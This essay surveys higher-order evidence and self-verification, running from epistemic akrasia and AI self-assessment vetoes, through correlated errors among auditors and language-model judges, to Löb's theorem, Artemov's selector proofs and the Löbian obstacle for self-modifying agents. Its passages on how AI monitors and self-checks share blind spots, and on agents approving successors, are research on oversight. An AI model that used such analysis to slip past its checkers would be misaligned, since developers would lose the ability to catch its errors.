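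Elga's solution is to give ground in disagreements about most subjects, but not in disagreements about whether to give ground. He argues that this exception is not special pleading, and compares it to a product-review magazine that always ranks itself first among such magazines. Its editors present their advice about toasters as good, and they can't consistently do that while telling readers that another magazine's contrary advice is better.

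Christensen defends a different solution. He thinks a principle about higher-order evidence can be correct and binding on someone even when she has good reason to doubt it. She should then keep following the principle without being sure that doing so is rational. This avoids the incoherent advice without exempting the principle from doubt, but it implies that a rational person can sometimes be akratic.

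An agent may still have a rule for when to change its habits. For example, it might rely on its own forecasts until their average penalty exceeds some limit, and then use someone else's. But that rule is part of the agent's method, and the switch may never happen if the limit is badly chosen or the agent keeps poor records. A bad method can also meet Elga's condition, just as it can be immodest in Lewis's sense.

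### When an AI agent rejects its own conclusion

Developers can build rules about self-doubt into an AI system. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an agent that examines some software and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations of this kind are usually defective, though the evaluator cannot point to a mistake. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion, so it is epistemically akratic.

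A developer might add a *veto*, which withdraws every conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. To show how this could do harm, Agolli invents a set of 1,000 rejected conclusions. Sound reasoning produced 100, and defective reasoning produced 900. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping a defective one, and gets nothing for dropping either. It scores 0 if it drops them all and −800 if it keeps them all.

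Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that its self-assessment cannot use. The signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. The self-assessment uses a separate clue, such as the result of a rough check, and approves a conclusion only when that clue is favourable. The table shows how the cases divide.

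| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

A check that is reliable overall can be unreliable in the cases where it overrules a conclusion. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but the veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of these, so adding the veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37.

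The self-assessment is still useful. Suppose the agent also scores a point for reporting a sound conclusion, loses one for reporting a defective one, and loses 0.2 points for each conclusion it has checked first. If it reports the 101 disputed conclusions without checking them, it scores 57 − 44 = 13. If it has them all checked and reports only the sound ones, it scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves, checking would lose more points than it saves. Agolli therefore recommends treating a negative self-assessment as a reason to investigate a conclusion, and as grounds for mandatory withdrawal only if there is evidence that this improves the results.

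The example works because the signal is good. If it were present in more than 95 of the defective cases, the agent would do better to drop every conclusion. The agent cannot tell whether the signal is good enough from how often its conclusions and self-assessments conflict. Agolli describes two groups of 1,000 cases in which the self-assessment rejects everything and the agent keeps 140 conclusions anyway. In one group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so a veto would do harm. In the other, only 45 are, so a veto would help. The conflicts look the same in both groups, so somebody has to compare the conclusions with the facts to tell them apart.

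Agolli does not claim that any existing system has such a signal, but there is some evidence that language models contain information about their mistakes that they do not report. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier to detect errors from a model's internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 on one set of questions, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. However, the classifier was trained to detect wrong answers, so it could miss bad reasoning that led to a correct one.

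### What a second auditor adds

An agent that cannot settle a doubt about itself can ask someone else. How much this helps depends on whether the other person makes the same mistakes. Suppose two auditors examine a company's accounts, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

But suppose they trained from the same manual, which leaves out a type of fraud that accounts for 8 per cent of all faults. Each auditor misses all of these, which make up 8 of his 10 percentage points. The other 2 points are independent mistakes among the remaining 92 per cent of faults. The two auditors together now miss

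0.08 + 0.92 × (0.02/0.92)² ≈ 0.0804, or about 8 per cent.

Each auditor is as accurate as before, but the second catches only about a fifth of what the first missed, instead of nine-tenths. A third auditor who used the same manual would make almost no difference, whereas three independent auditors would together miss only one fault in a thousand.

A shared flaw also affects how confident the company's owner should be when both auditors approve. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the accounts contain a fault, and the auditors never report a fault where there is none. After one approval, the probability of a fault is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. A second approval lowers it to 1 per cent if the auditors are independent, but only to about 7 per cent if they share the flaw. If she wrongly assumes they are independent, she will be far too confident.

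She cannot discover the shared flaw by checking whether the auditors agree, just as Roxanne could not tell a reliable gauge from one wired backwards by comparing its readings with one another. She could plant faults in test accounts and see which ones the auditors miss. But she would have to include the type of fraud they overlook, and she may have read the same manual they did and so not think of it.

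### Language models that check themselves

Researchers can study self-checking directly in language models. A model reviews its own answer with much the same training and abilities that it used to write it, so one would expect the review to have many of the same blind spots. Agolli collects several studies that support this. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse, though newer models may do better.

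Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) and Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models also tend to favour their own outputs when acting as evaluators. This does the most damage when the output is wrong, because the evaluator then approves the mistake it was meant to catch.

Training can make matters worse if it rewards a model according to the model's own verdicts. David Africa and Hans Ting (2025) found that a model's grades for itself rose without a matching rise in accuracy. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for agreeing with their own majority answer, and performance suddenly collapsed after prolonged training. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, the majority will usually be wrong, so this reward will make the wrong answer more common.

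A different model should be a better checker if it does not have the same faults. But models from different companies can share a tendency, as a test reported in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) shows. Models rated the strength of arguments that stayed the same while the group named as their author changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average rating of 0.359 when it was attributed to the peace group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.742 and 0.721, respectively.

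The effect of the name depended on the content of the argument, whereas a general preference for one group would have produced the same gap for both arguments. In tests with German and Swiss groups, this kind of effect exceeded 0.05 in at least one comparison from each country for GPT-6 Sol and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It was below 0.05 in every comparison for the older GPT-4o. Using Claude Sonnet 5 to check GPT-6 Sol's ratings might therefore leave some of the distortion in place. The test does not measure how often the models make the same mistake, and Loi argues that it is sometimes reasonable to consider who is speaking. A developer who wants to rely on two models would need to count how often both are wrong on the same question, using questions with known answers, as the company's owner would with her test accounts.

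### Consulting a model and making an observation

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that consulting a second model adds no observation. Many AI agents can call *tools*, such as a database or a sensor, and treat the results as observations. Sometimes the tool is another language model. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks a "risk expert" to assess a task and receives the answer "High risk". The software records this answer as it would a sensor reading, although the second model has only read the agent's question and produced an opinion.

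Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering*, because a claim with weak support gains standing just by passing through a trusted channel. They divide tools into three classes. *Observers*, such as sensors, report on the world. *Computations*, such as sorting a list, transform existing observations in a fixed way. *Generators*, such as language models, produce new claims. They argue that if software treats all three alike, circular justification is unavoidable, and that a more capable second model would not help. They propose labeling each tool with its class and never counting a generator's output as an observation.

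They are right that two models cannot determine by talking to each other whether a factory valve is open. If both rely on the same out-of-date plan, they may both report that the valve is closed, so someone has to go and look. Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, makes a related proposal that software monitoring an AI agent should have at least one source of information that the agent neither produces nor passes on. Wetzk has not yet tested this design, but it follows the same principle as Roxanne's second gauge.

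But checking a claim does not always require a new observation. The friend who examined the mathematician's proof in Reid's example had no information that the mathematician lacked, but his agreement still gave the proof some support because he might have noticed a mistake. The pilot's friend on the ground can help in the same way by repeating her calculation from the same figures. Romanchuk and Bondar reach a stronger conclusion because they count a step as adding support only if it brings in new observations or rules that someone has independently validated. A second model's record on questions with known answers also consists of observations. If that record is good and the model's errors are independent of the agent's, the model's verdict is evidence that the agent reasoned correctly, though it does not show that the figures they both started from were right.

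### Accepting a verdict and acting on it

Even an excellent outside checker can help an agent correct itself only if the agent accepts the checker's verdict. The agent must use its own norms to judge whether the checker is reliable and what follows from the verdict. A counter-inductor who learns that a checker has nearly always been right will expect the checker to be wrong this time. An agent may also take each criticism as further reason to distrust the critic, like someone who has decided that a source always lies. If a model's rating of an argument depends on whose name is attached, its response to criticism may depend on who it thinks the critic is.

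Other people can act on a verdict that the agent rejects. If a co-pilot wearing an oxygen mask sees that the pilot is confused, he can take the controls while she is still sure of her calculation. Developers who discover that an AI system approves bad answers can retrain it or stop using it, even if it still rates those answers as good. They need enough access to find the fault and enough control to act on it. They also rely on their own norms, and if they learned to recognise good answers from the system's assessments, they may approve the same bad answers.

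## What a formal system can prove about its own soundness

Outside checkers rely on their own norms, which may be as faulty as the agent's. An agent could instead try to prove that its own reasoning is sound, and logicians have worked out how far a formal system can do this. Their standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. PA also has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express. Under each axiom, all numbers have the property if zero has it and if, whenever a number has it, the next number does too.

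These axioms are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to use them to reason about proofs. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this proof proves this formula" becomes a claim about two numbers, which anyone can check by calculation. Let □P stand for the sentence of arithmetic that means "PA proves P". Since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. The sentence "not □(0 = 1)", known as Con(PA), therefore means that PA is consistent.

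### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result:

*If PA proves "if □P, then P", then PA proves P.*

The sentence "if □P, then P" means that if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can prove this sentence when P is "2 + 2 = 4", but only because it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", although we would expect that to be true of any system we trusted.

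Both theorems hold for any system S whose axioms a computer could list, as long as S has enough arithmetic to meet three conditions. Here □ means "S proves".

1. If S proves P, then S proves □P.
2. S proves "if □(if P, then Q), then if □P, then □Q".
3. S proves "if □P, then □□P".

The first condition holds because any particular proof can be checked by calculation within S. The second means that S can prove its theorems are closed under modus ponens, and the third that S can prove it satisfies the first. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) notes that very weak systems may fail the third condition, and that Robert Jeroslow managed without it by slightly changing the formula for consistency.

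Löb's proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct, for any P, a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Suppose that S proves "if □P, then P". S can then prove each of these lines:

1. If □P, then P. (The assumption)
2. L if and only if (if □L, then P). (The construction of L)
3. □(if L, then (if □L, then P)). (Line 2 and condition 1)
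4. If □L, then □(if □L, then P). (Line 3 and condition 2)
5. If □L, then (if □□L, then □P). (Line 4 and condition 2)
6. If □L, then □□L. (Condition 3)
7. If □L, then □P. (Lines 5 and 6)
8. If □L, then P. (Lines 7 and 1)
9. L. (Lines 8 and 2)
10. □L. (Line 9 and condition 1)
11. P. (Lines 8 and 10)

Up to line 7, S has proved only that if L is provable, then P is provable. Line 8 uses the assumption that P is true if it is provable to get "if □L, then P". That statement is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L, and P follows.

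To get Gödel's theorem, let P be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "not □(0 = 1)", which is the statement that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proves this statement, then S proves 0 = 1. So S can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

### What a proof of consistency would tell a doubter

Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that PA is inconsistent, and she looks for a proof of Con(PA) in PA to reassure herself. PA proves Con(PA) only if it is inconsistent, in which case it proves every sentence. Finding a proof should therefore raise her probability that PA is inconsistent from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, while failing to find one is weak evidence that PA is consistent. Her search can therefore count against PA, whereas Roxanne's no-lose investigation could not count against her gauge.

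A consistent system can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. Assume PA is consistent, and let T be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent, because a contradiction in T would yield a proof of Con(PA) in PA. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and since T includes all of PA's axioms, it also proves that T is inconsistent. T is therefore consistent but unsound, like the system with the false axiom about white swans.

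### Agents that reason about their own beliefs

Raymond Smullyan pointed out in 1986 that the same reasoning applies to an agent's beliefs if we read □P as "the agent believes P". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, uses this parallel to examine the logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists most often use for knowledge and belief. The usual logic of belief describes an ideal agent who

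- believes every theorem of the logic,
- believes whatever follows by modus ponens from her other beliefs,
- believes that she believes each thing she believes,
- believes that she lacks each belief she lacks, and
- never believes a contradiction.

The first three rules correspond to Löb's conditions. If the agent can also form sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then P", Löb's theorem holds for her beliefs, and the logic becomes contradictory. Under the last rule, she never believes a contradiction, so the statement "if she believes a contradiction, it is true" holds trivially. She believes this statement because it is a theorem of the logic. By Löb's theorem, she then believes a contradiction, which the last rule forbids. Ahrenbach calls this application of Gödel's theorem to belief the "Consistency Disaster".

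The standard logic of knowledge fails more directly. One of its rules is that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent knows this rule, so by Löb's theorem she knows every proposition, including 0 = 1, which must then be true. Ahrenbach finds the same problem in Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge and in a logic that Kraus and Lehmann designed for knowledge and belief together.

Banning self-referential sentences would avoid the contradictions. Ahrenbach replies that people can easily reason about such sentences, so a logic without them does not describe agents like us. Game theorists even use one to define common knowledge of P, roughly "P, and everybody knows this sentence".

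He repairs the logics by dropping the rule that if an agent believes something, she also believes that she believes it. He also drops the corresponding rule about beliefs she lacks, because it would bring the first rule back. He replaces them with a weaker requirement, that she never believes something while also believing that she doesn't know it. An even weaker version requires only that, when she believes something, she does not *know* that she doesn't know it. Requiring her to believe that all her beliefs are knowledge would be too strong, since it would restore the first rule and Löb's theorem with it.

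Ahrenbach's repairs block Löb's argument, but knowledge can still lead to a contradiction. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that a contradiction follows from just two rules, that whatever an agent knows is true and that she knows every theorem. Let M be the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If she knows M, then M is true, so she does not know it. Therefore she does not know M, which makes M true. This proves M, and she knows every theorem, so she also knows M, which is a contradiction. Both repaired logics keep these two rules, so they still become contradictory if the agent can form M. The argument does not work for belief, because a belief can be false.

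The repair for belief limits a self-audit, since the agent may have beliefs that she does not believe she has. Smullyan described a different kind of agent, which he called modest, who keeps Löb's theorem and gives up general confidence in her own beliefs. Unless she already believes a claim, she is not confident that her belief in it would be accurate. Ahrenbach rejected this approach because it would require giving up the rule that knowledge is true or the rule that a rational agent's beliefs are consistent.

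### Adding a statement of soundness

An agent that trusts PA can add its trust to PA as a new axiom. Logicians call such axioms *reflection principles*. Con(PA) is a weak one. A stronger principle adds "if □P, then P" for every sentence P. *Uniform* reflection is stronger still, and adds for every property F:

*If PA proves F(n) for each number n, then every number has F.*

The system PA + Con(PA) proves that PA is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem it does not prove its own consistency. One can add a statement of its consistency as a new axiom, then do the same for the resulting system, and so on. After infinitely many steps, one can combine all the axioms added so far into a single system and continue from there.

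In 1939 Alan Turing showed that for any true statement that every number has some property we can check by calculation, one of these sequences proves it soon after the first infinite stage. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that repeating uniform reflection can prove every true sentence of arithmetic. But an agent can't use these results to reach the whole truth just by repeatedly affirming its trust in itself. An infinite stage needs a description of the systems it combines, and Turing's method builds the truth of the statement into that description. To recognise the description as a proper one, the agent would already have to know that the statement is true.

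Some philosophers, following Feferman, hold that anyone who accepts a system is already committed to its soundness. On this view, adding Con(PA) to PA only makes explicit what a person accepted when she accepted PA. Walter Dean objects that someone might have a principled reason to accept exactly the theorems of PA, for example that she thinks they mark the limit of a certain kind of reasoning, and that this reason need not extend to a statement PA cannot prove.

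Even if Feferman is right that accepting a system commits a person to its soundness, people who accept unsound systems have the same commitment. Stating it can sometimes help them find the error. Suppose someone accepts T, which consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) and the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. If she adds the statement that T is consistent, she gets a contradiction, because T already proves that T is inconsistent. But if her false axiom were about swans instead, she could add the statement that her system is consistent without getting a contradiction.

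One can also prove PA consistent in a different system. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that Gödel's theorem allows this system to be neither weaker nor stronger than PA. It can have much less induction than PA in most respects but an extra axiom that PA cannot prove. Gerhard Gentzen gave a proof of this kind in 1936. Such a proof is useful to someone who trusts the extra axiom more than she trusts PA, but she can ask for a consistency proof of the new system too, and so on without end.

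### Willard's self-verifying systems

From the 1990s, Dan Willard developed systems of arithmetic that avoid Gödel's theorem by being too weak to meet its conditions. They start from subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication, and they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Some versions cannot even prove that every two numbers have a sum. Without these facts, a system cannot carry out the reasoning about codes that Gödel's theorem needs. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) explains that in weak systems, definitions of consistency that restrict the permitted kinds of proof behave differently from the usual one.

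Willard's systems can prove their own consistency, but only because he adds it as an axiom. The axiom refers to the whole system, including itself, so the proof is one line long. By itself, this proof is worthless as evidence, since anyone can add the same axiom to an inconsistent system. Willard's result is interesting because he separately proves that adding the axiom doesn't make his systems inconsistent. That proof uses ordinary arithmetic, which is stronger than the systems he was checking.

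### Artemov's selector proof

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that PA can prove its own consistency without any such sacrifice. He first made the claim in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and restates it in *Provability of Consistency* (2026). He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) faithfully expresses PA's consistency.

His reason is that PA's axioms do not describe the natural numbers alone. They are also true of larger structures, which contain extra "numbers" that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, Con(PA) is false because an extra number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. But a real proof is a finite list of formulas, and its code is an ordinary number. Artemov therefore thinks that Con(PA) is too strong, because it also rules out proofs that nobody could write down. He prefers to express consistency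 by an infinite list of sentences:

- 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1.
- 1 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1.
- 2 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, and so on.

If PA is consistent, it proves each of these by a calculation. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) explains why this is not enough by itself to count as a proof of consistency within PA. We have established that PA proves every sentence in the list by assuming that PA is consistent, and PA has not verified it. So Artemov asks for a *selector proof*, which has two parts:

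- The *selector* is a procedure that takes any number n and constructs a PA-proof of the nth sentence in the list.
- The *verifier* is a single PA-proof that the selector always succeeds.

Artemov thinks mathematicians use such proofs all the time without naming them. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a method for calculating the coefficients of the product of any given pair and proving them correct.

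His selector for consistency works on a derivation d, a finite list of formulas that follows PA's rules. It goes through these steps:

1. Find a limit on how complex the formulas in d are.
2. Construct a formula that defines truth for all sentences up to that limit. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define truth for every sentence of arithmetic, but one can do it for sentences of limited complexity.
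3. Prove that every axiom in d is true by this definition and that the rules of inference lead from truths to truths.
4. Conclude that every line of d is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, d does not end with it.

A computer could carry out these steps for any d, and PA can prove that they always produce a correct PA-proof. What PA has proved is therefore

*For every x, s(x) is a PA-proof of "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1",*

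where s is the selector. Nobody in the debate disputes this theorem. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* accepts Artemov's reading of it, and thinks he has vindicated to some extent the programme of David Hilbert, who in the 1920s hoped to prove mathematics consistent by elementary means. Grobner extends the method to other systems, including the standard axioms of set theory.

### A selector that works on a proof of 0 = 1

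Artemov describes another selector that makes the theorem look less impressive. It takes a number x and checks whether x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation as a PA-proof that x is no such code. If x is such a code, it extends the coded proof by deriving "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" from the contradiction. The derived sentence is false, but an inconsistent system proves false sentences too. The selector succeeds in either case, and PA can verify that it does.

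This procedure does not depend on PA being consistent. Richard Kimberly Heck made a similar point in the mailing-list exchange *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). The theory PA + "0 = 1" is inconsistent, yet a system much weaker than PA can prove, for every n, that this theory proves "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1".

Artemov answers that the contrived selector is not a genuine proof of consistency. He requires an ordinary mathematical argument that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, which he calls a *contentual* proof. Formalising that argument in PA then shows only that it uses no assumptions from outside PA. His own selector comes from a contentual argument about truth, whereas the contrived one relies on a trick. He says the contentual argument would fail if PA were inconsistent.

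He adds that defenders of the usual view also have to exclude contrived definitions of consistency. J. Barkley Rosser devised a formula that counts a proof of 0 = 1 only if no earlier proof refutes 0 = 1. PA can prove that it is consistent in Rosser's sense, and so can many inconsistent systems. Logicians reject this formula because it does not mean what "consistent" normally means, which they have to judge informally.

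This is a fair reply to anyone who wants the question settled by symbols alone, but it gives little help to someone who doubts PA. If PA were inconsistent and she gave Artemov's own selector a real proof of 0 = 1, it too would construct a correct PA-proof that the proof she supplied does not prove 0 = 1. The verified theorem would be the same. Only the informal argument could persuade her that PA is consistent, and that argument uses PA's axioms to show that those axioms are true. It is rule-circular, like Boghossian's argument for modus ponens, so it may satisfy people who already accept PA, but a doubter has no reason to accept it.

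### From "each is provable" to "each is true"

Critics object that Artemov has proved the wrong thing. His verifier shows that PA *proves* each sentence in the list. To conclude that each sentence is *true*, and hence that PA is consistent, we have to trust PA's proofs, but the consistency proof was supposed to support that trust. This objection appears in discussion slides posted with Artemov's 2025 talk at the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow, *Representing and proving the consistency of PA in PA*. The seminar's page does not identify who wrote the slides.

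Artemov can reply that PA can take this step for any particular number. For each number m and sentence P, PA proves "if m is the code of a proof of P, then P". If m is such a code, PA proves P, and the conditional follows. If it isn't, PA proves that by calculation, and the conditional again follows. So from "s(7) is a proof that 7 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", PA can prove that 7 is not such a code. Artemov calls this *explicit* reflection because it concerns a given proof. The principle "if □P, then P", which Löb's theorem restricts, instead concerns any proof there might be.

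But PA can do this only for one number at a time. Artemov's own result in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) strengthens the critics' case. The sentences in his list are simple enough for PA to define truth for all of them, so PA can express "every sentence in the list is true" as a single claim. He shows that PA proves this claim equivalent to Con(PA), so by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove the claim if PA is consistent. Artemov uses the equivalence to help argue that the list represents consistency, but it also means that PA cannot get from "each is provable" to "each is true".

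The critic who made the slides also rejects Artemov's complaint that Con(PA) is about too many numbers. When we use PA to reason about ordinary numbers, "for every x" means every ordinary number, and Con(PA) means just that nobody can prove 0 = 1 in PA. If the existence of other structures changed what "for every x" means, it would do so in every general theorem of arithmetic, including the theorem that every number is a sum of four squares, which nobody objects to on these grounds.

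The critic thinks that if we count selector proofs as proofs in PA, we are no longer talking about ordinary PA. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, replies that selector proofs add no theorems, since PA already proves each sentence that a selector proof covers. Both are right, because PA proves the same sentences as before, but Artemov has extended what it means for PA to prove a general claim. His conclusion about consistency depends on that extension.

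Other logicians question how new the result is, or whether it serves Hilbert's purpose. Chow (2019) observes that logicians have long known similar facts, such as that set theory proves that any given finite set of its own axioms has a model. In *Provability of Consistency* (2019), another thread on the same mailing list, Anton Freund argues that Hilbert's programme was less about consistency than about a form of reflection, which would assure us that simple general statements proved by advanced methods are true. Artemov calls Freund's message mathematically correct but "not quite relevant".

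### Compact proofs

The debate has produced a clearer account of what Gödel's theorem forbids. Artemov calls a selector proof *compact* if PA can prove that all the proofs the selector constructs use only axioms from one finite part of PA. Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA proves the consistency of every finite part of itself. PA can also prove, for any one of these parts, that whatever the part proves is true. So if a selector proof is compact, PA can use the fact that each instance is provable to prove that every number has the property. Artemov credits this observation to Elijah Gadsby.

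A compact selector proof of consistency would yield an ordinary proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA is consistent. Artemov's proof is not compact, because derivations with more complex formulas require more axioms of induction, and no finite number is enough for them all. The contrived selector is not compact either, but for a different reason. If PA is consistent, every proof the selector constructs is a simple calculation that needs only a few axioms. PA cannot prove this, because it cannot rule out that the selector will encounter a proof of 0 = 1 and have to use whatever axioms that proof contains.

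Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side on whether Artemov has proved consistency, but explains exactly when a selector proof of consistency exists. One system S can give a selector proof that another system W is consistent precisely when S proves

*If S is consistent, then W is consistent.*

This condition can be informative when S and W are different systems, and logicians have used selectors to prove results of this kind. It also implies that PA cannot give a selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, because PA + Con(PA) could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if that system is consistent. But when S and W are the same system, the condition is that S proves "if S is consistent, then S is consistent", which every system proves, including inconsistent ones. Gadsby adds that selectors obtained from his general result are of the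 contrived kind, so Artemov can still say that his own proof contains something more, but whatever more it contains is in the informal argument.

Artemov concludes that logic does not prevent AI systems from verifying their own derivations. An AI system that reasoned in PA could check each derivation it produced, but it would only have to read the last line to see whether the derivation ends in 0 = 1. An agent deciding whether to build a successor needs to trust proofs that nobody has written yet, and it cannot check those one at a time.

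## Why an agent cannot simply trust a successor that reasons as it does

Suppose a computer controls the gates of a reservoir above a town. It moves a gate only after proving, in a formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic, that the movement will not flood the town. Its engineers then offer it a faster replacement with the same goal, formal system and rule. The old controller can read the replacement's program and prove that it follows the rule. Even with that proof, the old controller's own rule prevents it from approving the replacement.

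Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, identified this difficulty and called it the Löbian obstacle. They wanted agents that *tile*, meaning that each approves building a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves another, and so on. An agent that rewrites its own program also needs to tile, because the rewritten version is in effect its successor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat this as part of a wider problem they call robust delegation. The first agent starts with all the power because it decides what to build, but its successor may be much more intelligent.

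### The step that Löb's theorem blocks

Call the old controller A and the new one B. Before A switches B on, it has to prove that doing so will not flood the town. It might reason like this:

1. If I switch B on, B will take some action b.
2. B takes an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
3. So S proves that b is safe.
4. So b is safe, and the town will not flood.

The step from line 3 to line 4 needs the principle "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for actions that it already proves are safe. A could therefore complete the argument if it could prove in advance that everything B can do is safe. But B can open every gate during a storm. If S is sound, it does not prove that this is safe, so A cannot prove that if B found a proof that opening the gates is safe, opening them would be safe.

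A has read B's whole program, so it does not lack information about B. A could avoid the problem by predicting exactly what B will do and checking those actions, but then it would gain little by building B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think an agent should be able to approve a more intelligent successor without predicting its particular actions.

The same gap affects an agent that only wants a second opinion. Weaver's (2013) *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in S. The assistant reports that it has proved a certain action safe. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S, but it can conclude only that S proves the action safe. To act, it must fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. It cannot rely on its own future proofs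 either. It may have a short argument that a proof exists when the proof itself would be too long to write down.

### Loosening the rule for action

One could let the machine act whenever it proves that S proves an action safe. Weaver points out that this solves the problem of the assistant, but some similar cases remain. The machine might prove that an action is "either safe or provably safe" without being able to prove either half. Or its condition for acting might be that every number has some property, and it might prove only that S can prove this of each number separately. It cannot always infer the general claim from this, as with Artemov's list of sentences about consistency.

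A more generous rule would call an action *acceptable* if it is safe or if S proves that it is acceptable. This rule would allow the controller to open all the gates in a storm. By definition, if S proves that an action is acceptable, then it is acceptable. S can prove this implication for each action, so by Löb's theorem S proves that every action is acceptable, without needing a proof that any of them is safe.

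### Trust that runs out after three generations

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic together with the facts about the reservoir. Let S₁ be S₀ with added axioms stating that whatever S₀ proves is true, and let S₂ be S₁ with the same kind of axioms about S₁. Three generations of controllers could then go as follows:

- The first uses S₂ and builds a controller that uses S₁. It can complete the argument above because "whatever S₁ proves is true" follows from its axioms.
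- The second uses S₁ and builds a controller that uses S₀, for the same reason.
- The third uses S₀. It can still move the gates, but it has no axioms that allow it to trust S₀, so it can't approve a successor like itself.

If the first controller used S₁₀₀ instead, the family would last for 101 generations. A controller using all the numbered systems combined could trust any Sₙ, but it would have to choose a particular n for its successor, which could then be followed by only n more generations. Larger infinite stages would not let the family continue forever, because every descent through them also ends after finitely many steps.

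Each generation can also prove less mathematics than the one before. In one game, a hero cuts off a hydra's heads while it grows new ones by a fixed rule. Peano arithmetic can prove, for each fixed height, that the hero beats any hydra of that height. It cannot prove that he beats hydras of every height, but adding suitable axioms about the soundness of arithmetic makes this provable. The third controller might therefore have to reject a good plan that the first could have approved, which makes this a poor design for agents that are supposed to improve themselves.

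Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried reversing the series, using an endless sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, ... in which each includes axioms for trusting the next. In the simplest version, T₀ can convert any of its proofs into a proof in T₁ by adding one to every index. Because T₀ trusts proofs in T₁, it must then trust its own, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent.

They prevented this by attaching to each number n the condition that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, T₀ can prove the condition for each number separately but not for all numbers together, so it can trust T₁ without being able to convert all its own proofs. Every agent in the series can then approve the next, and none falls below a fixed level of strength. However, T₀ proves that set theory is inconsistent, so an agent using it could trust its successor only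 by accepting a claim that most mathematicians think is false.

### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, gives every generation the same system. They add a symbol k for a whole number that the axioms never specify, and an axiom that if k is above zero and the system proves a statement about k, then the statement is true with k − 1 in place of k.

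Suppose each controller now takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for k steps. A considers two cases:

- If k is zero, switching B on is safe for k steps, because no steps have to be safe.
- If k is above zero, B will act only on a proof that its action is safe for k steps. By the new axiom, the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Switching B on takes one harmless step before that, so it is safe for 1 + (k − 1) = k steps.

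A has proved what its rule requires, so it can build B. B can build a third controller by the same argument, using the same system and rule. Since k has no fixed value, we can read the result as a guarantee for a million steps or any other number.

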